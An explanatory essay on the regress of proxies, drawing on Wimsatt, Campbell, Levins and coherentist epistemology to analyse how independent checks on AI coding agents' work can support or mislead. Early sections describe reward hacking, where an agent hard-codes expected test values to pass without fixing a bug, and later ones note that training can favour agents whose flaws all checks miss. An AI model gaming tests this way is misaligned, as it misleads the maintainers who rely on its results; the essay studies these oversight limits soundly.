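# Triangulation and robustness analysis as a response to the regress of proxies

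## Why every check needs another check

Triangulation means determining one thing in several ways and comparing the results. A navigator who gets the same position from the stars and from a radio beacon has triangulated in this sense. Robustness analysis is the philosopher William Wimsatt's name for the wider practice of looking for what stays the same across independent ways of investigating a thing, and explaining the cases where it doesn't. Scientists have long done both, but Wimsatt complained in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (1981) that they mostly left the subject to footnotes and passing remarks.

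Both practices are relevant when people want to know whether a system did what they wanted, which they can rarely observe directly. They look instead at a proxy, a measurable stand-in that is not guaranteed to track what they want. An exam mark is a proxy for understanding, and a student who memorises last year's paper can get the mark without the understanding. To find out whether the proxy is any good, people need another measure, but that measure is also a proxy, and the resulting series is called the regress of proxies. The problem is old, since nobody could check the first thermometers against a known true temperature. AI systems have made it pressing because they now produce more work than people can inspect and some work that few people can follow.

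### One patch and its judges

Suppose a software project has a bug, and a coding agent (an AI system that reads and edits code and runs programs on its own) writes a patch to fix it. The project's maintainers want a patch that removes the bug, breaks nothing else and leaves code that the next person can understand. No instrument measures all of that, so the maintainers rely on checks. A check is any procedure that returns a verdict or a score on an output, such as a test, an AI judge, a human review or a measured outcome.

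The quickest check is a set of unit tests, short programs that run one piece of the code on chosen inputs and compare the result with an expected value. They take seconds to run, but they cover only the inputs that somebody thought of, and the agent can usually read them. An agent could write code that returns the expected value for exactly the inputs in the test file, and so pass every test without fixing anything. This is called reward hacking, which means scoring well on a proxy without achieving what the proxy stood for. A training process that rewards passing tests can produce this behaviour even if no person or agent intends to cheat.

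An agent cannot tailor its code to hidden tests, so people trust them more, though they take more work to write and keep out of the agent's sight. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source projects, uses hidden tests that people screened for any that would reject a valid fix. But *Passing tests are not enough* (Baker, 2026) reports that in February 2026 OpenAI declared the benchmark a poor measure of frontier progress, because of contamination (benchmark material leaking into training data) and faults in the design of the tests. Hiding tests does not guarantee that they stay hidden or that they are well designed.

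So the project might turn to expert review. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared such review with automated tests in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). Four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 patches by AI agents, without knowing whether a person or a machine had written each one. They would have declined to merge roughly half of the patches that passed the automated grader, even after a correction for noise in their own decisions. Some patches ignored the project's style, some broke unrelated code, and some did not fix the issue. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had a single attempt with no feedback, so the figure is a poor guide to what current agents can do. It is better evidence that the tests passed many patches the maintainers would not have merged.

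The reviewers' verdicts need checking too. METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and the reviewers accepted only 68% of them. The reviewers therefore disagreed with earlier expert reviews on about a third of these patches. The set-up explains some of the disagreement, because the issues were old, the reviewers lacked their usual automated tools, and a project's standards can change over time. But the reviewers rated the average human patch as about 90% of the way to being mergeable, which METR takes as a sign that the remaining gap is partly a matter of taste.

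METR corrected for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by the rate for human patches, so a model whose patches were accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. This is sensible, and it is also an example of the regress within a single study. METR used reviewers to check the tests, then needed a check on the reviewers and relied on an older round of review. The extra check also took time, so the reviewers looked at only a random half of the human patches.

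The remaining check is months of use. If the project merges the patch and thousands of people run it, the maintainers will learn things that no reviewer foresaw, and most of them would trust a year without complaints over any review. This check is the slowest and potentially the most harmful, since users bear the effects of any fault it uncovers. It can still mislead, because a fault may appear only with a rare input. Users may also work around a bug without reporting it, or report it only after twenty other patches have been merged, which makes the cause harder to find. A count of bug reports measures only what people noticed and bothered to report, so it is another proxy.

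### The answer key is a check too

The series of checks may not stop even in subjects that have right answers. In these subjects, an examiner can appeal to ground truth, which here means a verdict that people treat as correct without further checking. Such a verdict can still be wrong, as one was in a recent case in theoretical physics.

Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, collected 50 unpublished research problems from specialists, each with a definite answer that nobody could look up or easily guess. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less without AI. The team converted the answers into numbers, partly to avoid asking an AI judge whether two formulas were equivalent, which would have introduced its own errors. The best agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at first seemed to have got several problems wrong. The team then looked more closely,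 consulted the specialists, and found subtle errors in the specialists' solutions. After the specialists corrected these, the agent's answer was right in every such case, and with web access it finished with 49 out of 50. A later automated analysis found two questions that had left a convention open, and the grading key now allows for the choices the agents made. Chandra and colleagues warn that they may have missed other ambiguities.

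These errors surfaced because the agent's answers differed from the key, which prompted a second look. If a specialist and the agent had made the same mistake, the answer would have matched the key and counted as a success. Some of the specialists had used AI tools to solve their problems, which makes a shared mistake more plausible. The specialists settled the disputed answers by rereading their own work, which is a better check than the first reading but still the same kind of check.

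### Vicarious selectors

The American psychologist Donald Campbell, who wrote about both measurement and the evolution of knowledge, described layered proxies decades before people began grading coding agents. He started with organisms. A bacterium with no memory finds food by moving blindly until it meets some. An animal with eyes can survey the ground first, so looking replaces much of this blind movement. Campbell called such a substitute a "vicarious selector".

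In Wimsatt's account, a vicarious selector is a selection procedure that stands in for another and uses fewer resources. It optimises an index that is only contingently connected to the one the original process optimises. When the conditions behind that connection fail, the result is systematic error, which Wimsatt regards as inevitable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Epistemology* reports Campbell's related caution that the newer shortcuts are more efficient than what they replace, but not necessarily more accurate.

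Shortcuts also build on other shortcuts. Natural selection shaped the sensations of reward and punishment, which determine which behaviours an animal learns. Learning therefore selects "on behalf of natural selection", a phrase from Peter Richerson and Robert Boyd quoted in the preface to Campbell's last paper (Evolution and Cognition, 1997). A taste for sugar, for example, tracked nourishment well enough until shops began selling sweets. By 1974 Campbell had listed ten levels, from memoryless search through instinct, imitation and language to science. He saw them as a nested hierarchy. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Evolutionary Epistemology* explains that a selector at one level of this hierarchy is itself subject to variation and to selection by another selector at a higher level.

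Unit tests stand in for review, and review for use, in much this way. Campbell's hierarchy ends in a check that doesn't depend on judgement, because an animal that walks off a cliff dies whatever it thought it saw. The software case is harder because a patch has no comparable final check. A crash happens whatever anyone thinks, but somebody still has to judge whether the patch was what the maintainers wanted.

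According to *The Organization of Knowledge* (2022), Campbell's theory also fails to explain what makes a substitute stand for something else. People who design checks face a practical version of this problem. An easy-to-run test may have correlated with good patches so far for a reason that will last, or for one that will disappear with the next model, and we can't tell which from its record alone.

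### Infinite monitoring chains

AI judges, language models that grade the work of other models, add layers of checking quickly and cheaply, but they raise the question of who grades them. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) describes two ways to end up without a ground truth for checking the judges. A firm that has automated a job may want to automate the supervision too, for economic reasons, or the models may be doing work that their supervisors do not understand. In both cases the judge needs a monitor, and that monitor needs another. On this account, such "infinite monitoring chains" are inevitable whenever people do not know the ground truth of the experts' decisions and do not want to trust the experts. Trusting the experts would end the chain, but whoever trusted them would bear the risk.

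The chain of checks is somewhat less hopeless than it sounds, because the task often gets simpler at each level. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety*, points out that while the model being judged may be writing an essay, its judge often only has to pick the better of two essays or call a tie. The judge is then taking a multiple-choice test, which is much easier to analyse than an essay but still needs an answer key. Human judgements are an unreliable key. On MT-Bench, a collection of such comparisons, they agree with one another only about 80% of the time. Corrada-Emmanuel therefore allows the key to be analysed as one more test taker that may be wrong, as it was in the physics benchmark.

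### Three replies to a regress

Philosophers have long worked on a general form of this problem, the regress of justification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* gives the example of Lucy, who thinks she will pass tomorrow's exam because she has prepared well and has done well before. But those reasons are beliefs too, so to support anything they need reasons of their own, which need further reasons in turn. There are three classical replies.

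Foundationalists stop the series at something that needs no support from other beliefs. Descartes wanted self-evident first principles, and the usual complaint is that very little of what people know follows from such principles. Benchmarks are foundationalist in practice, because their makers have to declare the tests or the maintainers the final authority in order to publish a score. This is often reasonable, but it is a decision to stop checking, and it can hide a lot of problems, as the reviewers found when they turned down a third of the merged human patches.

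The series can also go on forever, with a further reason behind every reason. Most people find this strange or impossible, since nobody holds infinitely many beliefs. An endless series of checks is impractical because each new layer tends to take more work than the one before, and the maintainers have to decide this week whether to merge.

Coherentists let the members of the set support one another. The crude version of this is circular. If the only reason to trust the tests is that they match the reviewers, and the only reason to trust the reviewers is that they match the tests, then their agreement gives no reason to trust either. Laurence BonJour defended a more careful version in 1985, which denies that justification runs in a line from one belief to the next. On this view, justification belongs first to a whole system of beliefs, and single beliefs are justified by being part of it.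 C. I. Lewis compared mutual support to testimony in a courtroom, where several witnesses who agree can establish what none of them could establish alone.

Triangulation is a version of this third reply. Campbell came to it from psychological testing, where he wrote that "we have only other invalid measures against which to validate our tests". He advised using several measures whose faults are as unrelated as possible. A century earlier, Charles Peirce had argued that reasoning should resemble a cable, whose many slender fibres hold together, more than a chain, which is no stronger than its weakest link.

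The standard objection to coherentism also applies to checks that support one another. A system of beliefs can be perfectly coherent and have no contact with the world, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the isolation objection. If a test suite, an AI judge and a human reviewer all rely on the same mistaken idea of what a function should do, they will agree about every patch. Many philosophers therefore retreat to weak foundationalism, a mixed position which holds that agreement cannot create justification from nothing but can strengthen beliefs that already have a little justification of their own.

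Agreement between checks can at most make a conclusion more probable. As Corrada-Emmanuel observes, two judges who disagree cannot both be perfect, but two who agree might both be right or both be wrong. How much agreement raises the probability must depend on how good each check is and how independent the checks are of one another. That independence is easy to lose. For example, METR told its reviewers that the patches had passed an automated grader, to make up for the tools the reviewers lacked, so their decisions to accept patches were not wholly independent of the tests.

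Agreement between checks may not count as evidence when somebody has optimised the thing being checked. Water boils at the same temperature however many thermometers are in the pan, but a coding agent's developers keep the versions that do well on the tests, and perhaps on the AI judge and human ratings too, whatever the reason those versions do well. After enough rounds of selection, the checks may agree because the patches are good, or because the developers have kept the agents whose mistakes all of the checks miss.

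## Robustness analysis in Campbell, Levins and Wimsatt

When Wimsatt gave robustness analysis its name, he was drawing mainly on Campbell and on Richard Levins, a biologist who built mathematical models of populations. Wimsatt thought that their methods, and many others in science, had four procedures in common:

1. Examine a variety of independent ways of deriving, identifying or measuring something.
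2. Look for what stays the same across their results.
3. Find out how far it stays the same, and on what conditions.
4. Explain the cases where it fails to stay the same.

People do the first two all the time without noticing. Looking at the edge of a table, touching it and knocking on it all place it in roughly the same spot, and very few illusions could fool all of these senses in the same way. The other two take more deliberate work. A software project might find that its unit tests and its reviewers agree about one-line fixes but not about patches that reorganise several files. That agreement is a reason to trust the tests on small fixes only, a limit that a single overall agreement rate would not have shown.

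### Learning from disagreement

Wimsatt credits Campbell with first seeing how much people can learn when two methods disagree. Suppose two instruments give conflicting readings of what is thought to be one object. A single object can't have both properties, so either the instruments are responding to different things, or at least one of them distorts what it responds to. If there is good reason to think it is one object, the difference must come from how each instrument interacts with it. By studying these interactions, the observer comes to understand the instruments better and can then correct for their biases to get a better estimate of the object.

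The same reasoning applies when a patch passes the tests but a reviewer rejects it. The reviewer may dislike the style, in which case the two checks measure different things and don't conflict. The reviewer may have thought of an input that the tests leave out, in which case the project gains a test. Or the reviewer may have misread the code, which is useful to know before the next review. Wimsatt warns that the less people already know, the less they learn from a mismatch. If the maintainers have only a "pass" and a "fail", they know that something is wrong but not where.

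Campbell gives an example of what people can lose if they keep only what is constant. Scientists sharpened faint satellite pictures of Mars by averaging many images, which reduced the random noise and made the planet's fixed features clearer. This also erased Deimos, one of the planet's moons, because it was never in the same place twice. The scientists knew Deimos was there, so they adjusted the program until it reappeared. Someone who had never heard of Deimos would have lost it with the noise. Averaging the verdicts of several checks carries the same risk, since a real fault that only one reviewer notices looks just like one reviewer's mistake.

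### Chains and parallel routes

Wimsatt's argument that independent routes make a conclusion safer uses elementary probability, which he borrowed from the engineering theory of reliability. If an argument has m steps, each with an independent probability p of being wrong, the probability that the whole argument is sound is (1 − p)^m. With a 5% chance of error at each step, that is about 60% for ten steps and 36% for twenty. A chain of reasoning is therefore less reliable than its weakest step, because any of the other steps might be wrong instead.

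Suppose that m independent routes lead to the same conclusion, that each fails with probability p, and that one good route is enough. The probability that all of them fail is p^m. For example, three routes that each fail 20% of the time all fail together only 0.8% of the time.

Wimsatt used these two formulas to criticise the ideal of a theory built like Euclid's geometry, with everything derived from a few axioms. The physicist Richard Feynman had contrasted this with a "Babylonian" style, in which a physicist knows many results, connects them in many ways, and can rebuild whatever gets forgotten or refuted. Reducing a theory to a few axioms lengthens the derivations and removes the alternative ones, and both changes make the theory less reliable if people make mistakes. An error also spreads further than in a Babylonian theory, where it stops at the first result that has other support.

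The parallel formula applies to checks if the project rejects every patch that fails any check. A bad patch then gets through only if every check misses it. If the tests, an AI judge and a reviewer each independently miss 20% of bad patches, 0.8% of bad patches get through. The formula does not apply if the project decides by majority vote, because a bad patch then gets through when at least two of the three checks miss it, which happens for 10.4% of bad patches.

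When any one objection is enough to reject a patch, a good patch has to pass every check, and its chance of doing so follows the chain formula. If each of the three checks wrongly rejects 10% of good patches, only 73% of good patches survive. Adding more checks will therefore reject more good work as well as more bad work.

The bigger problem is the assumption that the checks are independent. Suppose each check still misses 20% of bad patches, but half of each check's misses fall on the same patches, perhaps because the bug report was ambiguous and everyone misread it the same way. This is a shared error, a mistake that several checks make on the same items, so they agree on the wrong answer. At least 10% of bad patches now get through, more than twelve times what the formula predicts. A fourth check based on the same misreading would hardly help.

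Wimsatt calls the outcome an illusion of robustness and considers it the most striking way for the method to fail. He says such failures are hard to detect and very good investigators have missed them for long periods. One of his examples is the well-known criticism of IQ scales that the tests supposed to confirm one another were not really independent.

### Campbell's multiple operationalism

Campbell's interest in independent measures grew out of a dispute about what scientific terms mean. Definitional operationalists held that the procedure for measuring a quantity defines it. On that view, length measured with a ruler and length measured by timing a flash of light are different quantities, and it makes no sense to ask whether both procedures measure the same thing.

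Campbell objected that this left scientists no way to say that their instruments are imperfect, as they all know. A galvanometer, for instance, measures electric current by the movement of a needle. Its makers keep the needle light to reduce inertia and mount it on jewelled bearings to reduce friction, and its users may put it in a shielded room. None of this effort would make sense if the current were, by definition, whatever the needle showed.

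Campbell's alternative, multiple operationalism, treats every measure as only contingently connected with the quantity, so he advised using several measures with unrelated faults. Wimsatt adds that a quantity with only one measure might as well be defined by that measure, since nobody can test a claim about its value in any other way. For example, developers who define a good patch as one that passes the tests could never discover that their tests are bad.

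### A small multitrait-multimethod matrix

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, turned this advice into a procedure for psychological tests. Researchers measure at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and correlate every set of scores with every other. They include a second trait because agreement about one trait is ambiguous. For example, two teachers who agree about which pupils are clever may both be reporting which pupils are polite.

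To illustrate the procedure, suppose that an AI judge and a human reviewer each score the same 200 patches for correctness and for readability. Two traits and two methods give four sets of scores. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and a correlation of 0 means that they have no linear relation.

| | Judge: correctness | Judge: readability | Reviewer: correctness | Reviewer: readability |
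|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge: correctness** | (0.90) | | | |
| **Judge: readability** | 0.75 | (0.90) | | |
| **Reviewer: correctness** | 0.50 | 0.30 | (0.85) | |
| **Reviewer: readability** | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.35 | (0.85) |

The bracketed figures on the diagonal are reliabilities. Lancaster University's *Multitrait-multimethod matrix* explains that these estimate how consistent each measure is with itself, and are used because the correlation of a set of scores with itself would always be 1. The reliabilities should be high, and here they are. This shows only that the judge and the reviewer are each consistent, and either could still be measuring the wrong thing.

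Convergent validity is agreement between different methods of measuring the same trait. The judge's and reviewer's scores show some, correlating at 0.50 on correctness and 0.55 on readability. Someone who looked only at these correlations would probably conclude that the judge was a fair substitute for the reviewer on both traits.

Discriminant validity means that measures of different traits do not correlate too strongly. When both the trait and the method differ, the correlation is only 0.30, well below 0.50 and 0.55, which is a good sign. But the judge's two scores correlate at 0.75, so its correctness score is more closely related to its readability score than to the reviewer's correctness score. The reviewer's two scores correlate at only 0.35, which suggests that the two traits are not that closely related in the patches themselves. The most likely explanation is method bias, meaning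 that the judge's scores correlate because they come from the same method. Perhaps the judge forms one general impression, from tidy comments for example, and bases both scores on it.

Wimsatt points out that checking discriminant validity can also catch measures that agree because they are insensitive. Two thermometers stuck at 20 degrees agree perfectly. An AI judge that approves every patch agrees with the reviewer about all the good ones, so the agreement rate will be high if most patches are good.

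If tidy comments swayed the reviewer as much as the judge, the correlations of 0.30 would rise too, and the researchers couldn't tell from the matrix whether the two methods shared a bias or correct patches tended to be readable. To separate these explanations, they would need a third method that ignored comments, such as running the code.

When Campbell and Fiske proposed the matrix, they argued that very few of the traits studied in the social sciences showed much convergent and discriminant validity, and that this was a major difference from the natural sciences. Later researchers replaced the inspection of correlations with statistical models that try to split each score into a part due to the trait and a part due to the method. Marsh and colleagues (2026) say in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* that these models often fail to converge on a solution or leave it unclear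 which part is which, and that researchers don't agree on the best version. Marsh and colleagues therefore propose extending the original guidelines, which suggests that nobody has found an automatic way to separate a trait from the method used to measure it.

### Agreement among models

Levins addressed a different problem, which arises because population biologists can't represent a forest or a fishery in full detail. They build simplified models they know to be partly false, and then worry that a result comes from the simplifications. In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, Levins (1966) recommended treating the same problem with several models that make different simplifications but share a biological assumption. He called a result a robust theorem if all the models led to something similar. He summed up the idea as "our truth is the intersection of independent lies",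 a phrase philosophers have argued about ever since.

The stock example is a pair of equations for predators and prey, named after Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra. The equations are dV/dt = rV − aVP and dP/dt = baVP − qP, where V is the number of prey, P is the number of predators, r is the growth rate of the prey, a is how readily predators catch them, b is how well predators turn food into offspring, and q is the predators' death rate. The populations cycle around the point where both rates of change are zero, which is V = q/(ab) and P = r/a. A pesticide that kills both species lowers r and raises q, so the average number of predators falls and the average number of prey rises. If the prey is the pest, this makes the farmer's problem worse.

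These equations are false of every real population. They assume, for example, that prey would multiply without limit if there were no predators. But modellers get the same effect of pesticide when they add a limit on the prey's growth, and also when they simulate individual animals instead of using equations. The models all assume that more predators mean fewer prey and more prey mean more predators. The natural inference is that this feedback, rather than the false details, produces the result.

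Eronen argues in *Robustness and Reality* that deriving the same result from several models of a system is different from detecting something in several ways, although people often confuse the two. Each instrument adds a point of contact with the world, whereas a modeller can derive a robust theorem without making any observations. Eronen defends detection by several means as a guide to what is real, but adds that this kind of robustness comes in degrees and depends on the state of science at the time. Scientists have many independent ways to measure an object's temperature and so far very few to detect the Higgs boson, so they have a stronger justification for believing in the temperature than in the boson.

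A result can also seem secure for reasons unrelated to agreement. *Characterizing the Robustness of Science* (Soler, Trizio and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes robustness from what Wimsatt called generative entrenchment, where a result is hard to give up because so much later work depends on it. A benchmark that every laboratory reports may be entrenched without any independent evidence that it measures the right thing.

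Orzack and Sober (1993) made the main objection to Levins in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*. They argued that if several models imply a result and one of them is known to be true, the result is true. But if all the models are known to be false, or nobody knows whether any of them is true, their agreement doesn't show that the result is true. They therefore suspected Levins of offering a way to reach truths about nature without observing it.

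In *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, Levins (1993) replied that their criticism treats each model as simply true or false, when every useful model is partly both. He split each model into a core C, which all the models share, and a variable part V1, V2 and so on. If C implies the result R when combined with each admissible variable part, then C alone implies R. In practice modellers never cover every alternative, but the wider the range they try, the more confident they can be that R follows from C alone. On this account, biologists rely on observation both to choose a plausible core and to test what follows from it. Between these steps, they use several models to discover "how much we can get away with not knowing".

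The philosopher Michael Weisberg gave a similar answer to the objection in 2006. According to Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, Weisberg held that robustness analysis identifies a robust theorem but does not confirm it. The theorem has the form "other things being equal, if C then R", and modellers should then look for conditions under which the connection fails. Confirmation comes from the evidence that already justifies biologists in describing populations with this kind of mathematics. This answers the charge of getting facts from nothing, since the empirical support was there from the start. It also makes agreement between models less important than Levins's slogan suggests. Harris complains that Weisberg never makes this background confirmation clear enough to assess.

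### How independent the models must be

In 2010, Jaakko Kuorikoski, Aki Lehtinen and Caterina Marchionni made the stronger claim that agreement among models supports a conclusion in much the same way as agreement among instruments does, provided that the models' false assumptions are independent of one another. They reasoned that separate methods would be very unlikely to reach the same wrong answer by coincidence.

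Harris replies with the example of a person who steps on several scales from different manufacturers and reads 300 pounds on each. If the person weighs 300 pounds, the agreement is no coincidence, because that weight caused all the readings. Models have no such causal connection with the truth of their conclusions. If several models built on different falsehoods gave the same answer, their agreement would be surprising even if the answer were right.

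Harris also argues that the models can't be independent in the required sense, which is that, if R is true, learning that one model yields R should not change anyone's expectation that the next one will. The models share the core C, so it should. Harris then tries a weaker condition, which supposes both that R is true and that C produces it. This works better, but most models also share simplifications, so the first result is still informative about the second. Even models with no simplification in common can fail the condition. If two models use rival formulas for how many prey a predator eats, and at most one formula can be adequate, then the success of the first model is a reason to doubt the second.

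A later paper, *Derivational Robustness and Independence*, accepts most of this but argues that it matters less than it seems. Suppose a modeller derives R from the core and a dubious assumption A1, and suspects that A1 is responsible for R. If the modeller replaces A1 with A2 and still gets R, then R doesn't need A1. The modeller then has good reason to be somewhat more confident in the core, even without any independence condition. But high confidence requires what the paper calls Absolute Independence, which means that every assumption in the family of models is either true or demonstrably unnecessary for the result.

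The paper's example shows how much these standards differ. Economists who model where industries cluster can use different formulas for the cost of transport, and the clustering may survive a change of formula. But all the formulas imply that cost rises with distance, so swapping them tests only the details that vary between them, not this shared assumption. The assumption is probably true here, in which case leaving it untested does no harm, but if it were false, trying more formulas that contain it would not reveal the problem.

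Checks on AI work seem to fall between scales and models. Running a patch is like stepping on a scale, since what the patch does causes the reading. But a verdict also depends on an idea of what the patch should do. If five AI judges grade with the same written instructions, those instructions are a shared core, and the judges may agree because of them, whatever the patch is like. Testing this would require varying the instructions as well as the judges.

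### Twelve models of group selection

Wimsatt ended his paper with a case in which agreement among models misled a whole field. The case was group selection, which is natural selection between groups rather than individuals. A trait might spread because groups that have it do better, even if individuals with it are at a disadvantage within their group. The idea came under heavy attack from 1966 onwards, and leading theorists such as W. D. Hamilton, John Maynard Smith and E. O. Wilson argued that group selection had little effect.

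The mathematics seemed to support them. In 1978 the biologist Michael Wade surveyed twelve models of group selection. Group selection could happen in all of them, but in almost all it mattered only for extreme parameter values, which should be rare in nature. The models came from different biologists and mostly used different simplifying assumptions, so by Levins's standard the result looked like an excellent example of a robust theorem.

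Wade also ran an experiment with laboratory populations of the flour beetle *Tribolium*, comparing the effects of group and individual selection when they worked together and when they worked against each other. Group selection was strong, and over a wide range of conditions it overwhelmed individual selection in the opposite direction. This contradicted the models, so Wade looked for what they had in common.

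He found five recurring assumptions. Every model made at least three of them, and five models made all five. By Wimsatt's account, all five were biologically unrealistic, and each on its own strongly reduced the effect of group selection. One was that selection acts on alternative versions of a single gene, although Wade's experiments showed that it was acting on traits that involve many genes. Another amounted to random mating across the whole population, so in these models new groups blended the characteristics of the old ones. Ronald Fisher had shown in 1930 that blending inheritance makes evolution practically impossible, because it destroys the differences that selection acts on. A third assumption let groups differ in how long they lasted but not in how fast they reproduced, which left out the more powerful of the two effects. The models also tended to assume that group and individual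 selection always act in opposite directions, which is untenable for traits that involve many genes. Wimsatt leaves the details of the remaining assumption to Wade.

Some of the modellers were sympathetic to group selection, so they had not rigged the result. Wimsatt thought it wildly improbable that they would all by chance choose assumptions that counted against it. He argued instead that they shared habits of simplification. Biologists who think of a group as a collection of individuals will simplify the structure of the group and its surroundings first, and won't notice how much they have lost. He compared this to the method bias that Campbell and Fiske found in psychological tests, though here the method was a way of thinking.

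Wimsatt acknowledges that this explanation is a conjecture. The laboratory experiment with beetles can show that group selection is able to overpower individual selection, but not how often it does so in the wild. Still, the models' shared assumptions were already in print, and no one compared them until an unexpected result came from outside the models.

The case also shows that testing assumptions one at a time can miss a source of bias. Seven of the twelve models left out at least one of the five assumptions, and since almost all twelve reached the sceptical conclusion, some of those seven must have reached it without the missing assumption. By the standard of *Derivational Robustness and Independence*, that assumption is not at fault, because the result did not need it. But it still pushed towards the wrong answer in every model that included it, and the models without it reached the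 same answer only because they contained at least three others that pushed the same way.

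## How agreement raises probability, and what it needs first

Wimsatt's formula for parallel routes gives the share of bad patches that pass every check. Maintainers want to know how likely a passing patch is to be sound, which also depends on what share of the agent's patches are sound to begin with. If nearly all of them are bad, the few bad ones that pass can still outnumber the good ones.

Philosophers usually work out how agreement raises probability using the example of courtroom witnesses who all report the same thing. The same mathematics applies to checks that all pass the same output.

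### The witness model

Suppose that 10% of an agent's outputs are sound, and that each check passes 90% of the sound outputs and 30% of the unsound ones. Suppose also that the checks are conditionally independent, meaning that once we know whether an output is sound, one check's verdict gives no information about another's.

Out of 1,000 outputs, 100 are sound and 900 are not. The first check passes 90 of the sound ones and 270 of the unsound ones, so an output that passes has a 25% chance of being sound. The second check leaves 81 of each, which raises the chance to 50%. The third leaves about 73 sound outputs and 24 unsound ones, which raises it to 75%.

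The same calculation is shorter in odds. The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. The likelihood ratio of a pass is the probability that a sound output passes divided by the probability that an unsound one does, which here is 0.9/0.3 = 3. By Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, each independent pass multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio:

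odds after n passes = prior odds × L₁ × L₂ × … × Lₙ

The odds that the work is good start at 1/9, a probability of 10%. Three passes raise them to 1/9 × 27 = 3, or 75%, and five raise them to 1/9 × 243 = 27, or 96%, even though each check passes almost a third of the bad work.

A failure also has a likelihood ratio, here 0.1/0.7, or one seventh. Two passes and one failure therefore leave the probability at 12.5%, only slightly above where it started. Someone who left out the failure would report 50%.

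The multiplication is valid only because the checks are conditionally independent. If the three checks are copies, such as the same test suite run three times, the second and third passes are certain after the first. Each therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the probability after three passes is 25%, the same as after one.

Conditionally independent checks can still be correlated. Each check passes 36% of all outputs, but a second check passes 45% of the outputs that passed the first, because a larger share of those are sound. Good checks will agree more often than chance even if they have no errors in common, so their agreement is a sign of shared mistakes only if it is more frequent than their accuracy can explain.

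Independent checks are also useless without some accuracy. If a check passes 30% of sound outputs and 30% of unsound ones, its likelihood ratio is 1, and any number of such passes leaves the probability at 10%.

### A flaw that every check misses

Exact copies are an extreme case. More often, different checks share a blind spot. Suppose that a tenth of the unsound outputs have a flaw that every check misses, perhaps because they all rely on the same misreading of the bug report, and that the checks' other errors are independent. Each check still passes 30% of unsound outputs overall, so testing the checks one at a time would not reveal the shared blind spot. Each check must therefore pass about 22% of the unsound outputs that lack the flaw.

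Of the 1,000 outputs, 90 now have the flaw, and all 90 will pass however many checks the project adds. At most 100 sound outputs can pass with them, so at best 100 of the 190 passing outputs, or about 53%, are sound. In the formula, a sound output passes all the checks with a probability of at most 1, and an unsound one with a probability of at least 0.1, so the likelihood ratio for the whole set of passes can never exceed 10.

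With these particular checks, the probability doesn't even get that far:

| Unanimous passes | Independent checks | Copies of one check | Checks with a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 38% |
| 3 | 75% | 25% | 42% |
| 5 | 96% | 25% | 40% |
| 10 | more than 99% | 25% | 28% |

The last column falls after three passes because few ordinary bad outputs remain. Each extra check still rejects a tenth of the remaining sound outputs but none of the flawed ones. After 22 unanimous passes, the output is less likely to be sound than it was before any checks. A sound output would probably have failed at least one check by then, so an unbroken run of passes is evidence of the flaw.

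In general, if a fraction f of unsound outputs has such a flaw, the likelihood ratio cannot exceed 1/f, however many checks are used. Raising the probability from 10% to 95% takes a ratio of 171, so the flaw would have to affect fewer than one unsound output in 171, even if the checks were otherwise perfect. The highest probability the checks can support also depends on the prior. If half of the agent's outputs were sound, the same flaw would allow a probability of up to 91%. The maintainers could therefore raise this limit by improving the agent or by finding a check that catches the flaw, but not by adding more checks that miss it.

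The one-tenth figure is only an illustration. Researchers can measure how often AI judges make the same mistakes. Training an agent on its checks can make outputs with a shared flaw more common.

### Lewis and BonJour

All of this assumes that each check has some individual credibility, meaning that its result alone raises the probability of what it indicates. C. I. Lewis and Laurence BonJour disagreed about whether agreement can raise probability without this. If it can, checks could support one another even if none were credible individually, and the regress of proxies would be much less of a problem.

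Lewis's 1946 courtroom comparison involves witnesses who are rather unreliable but independent. He argued that their agreement makes the story very probable, because a false witness could have told so many other stories. He compared the chance of false witnesses agreeing to the chance of drawing one marble at a time from a very large number and getting the only white one each time. But Lewis insisted that each report must have some credibility of its own, since a novel can be detailed and perfectly consistent without giving anyone a reason to believe it.

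BonJour replied in 1985 that Lewis's own example showed that no initial credibility was necessary. He argued that if the witnesses are independent, enough agreement will leave truth-telling as the only available explanation, even if everyone knows the witnesses to be habitual liars.

Michael Huemer first argued against BonJour's claim in 1997, and Erik Olsson gave a more general proof in 2002. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the case of two witnesses as a conflict between three conditions. Let A be the claim that both witnesses report, and let E₁ and E₂ be their reports.

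1. The reports are conditionally independent: P(E₂ | E₁, A) = P(E₂ | A), and the same holds if A is false.
2. Neither report has individual credibility: P(A | E₁) = P(A) and P(A | E₂) = P(A).
3. The agreement supports the claim: P(A | E₁, E₂) > P(A).

These cannot all be true. The second condition implies that each report is equally likely whether A is true or false, so each has a likelihood ratio of 1. The first condition lets us multiply the ratios, and 1 × 1 = 1. On these definitions, Lewis was right that agreement can amplify credibility but not create it. Poston (2021), in *Explanatory coherence and the impossibility of confirmation by coherence*, gives a simple example. Tim and Tam each toss a coin to decide whether to report that an event happened. Both coins land heads, so both report it, but their agreement is no reason to believe it happened.

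### Ten suspects

BonJour's view still seems plausible in many cases, and an example from Roche's *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement* helps explain why. A crime has ten equally likely suspects, including Smith, and several independent witnesses all name Smith. Each witness is as likely to be a liar as a truth-teller. With enough such witnesses, it seems that Smith is almost certainly guilty.

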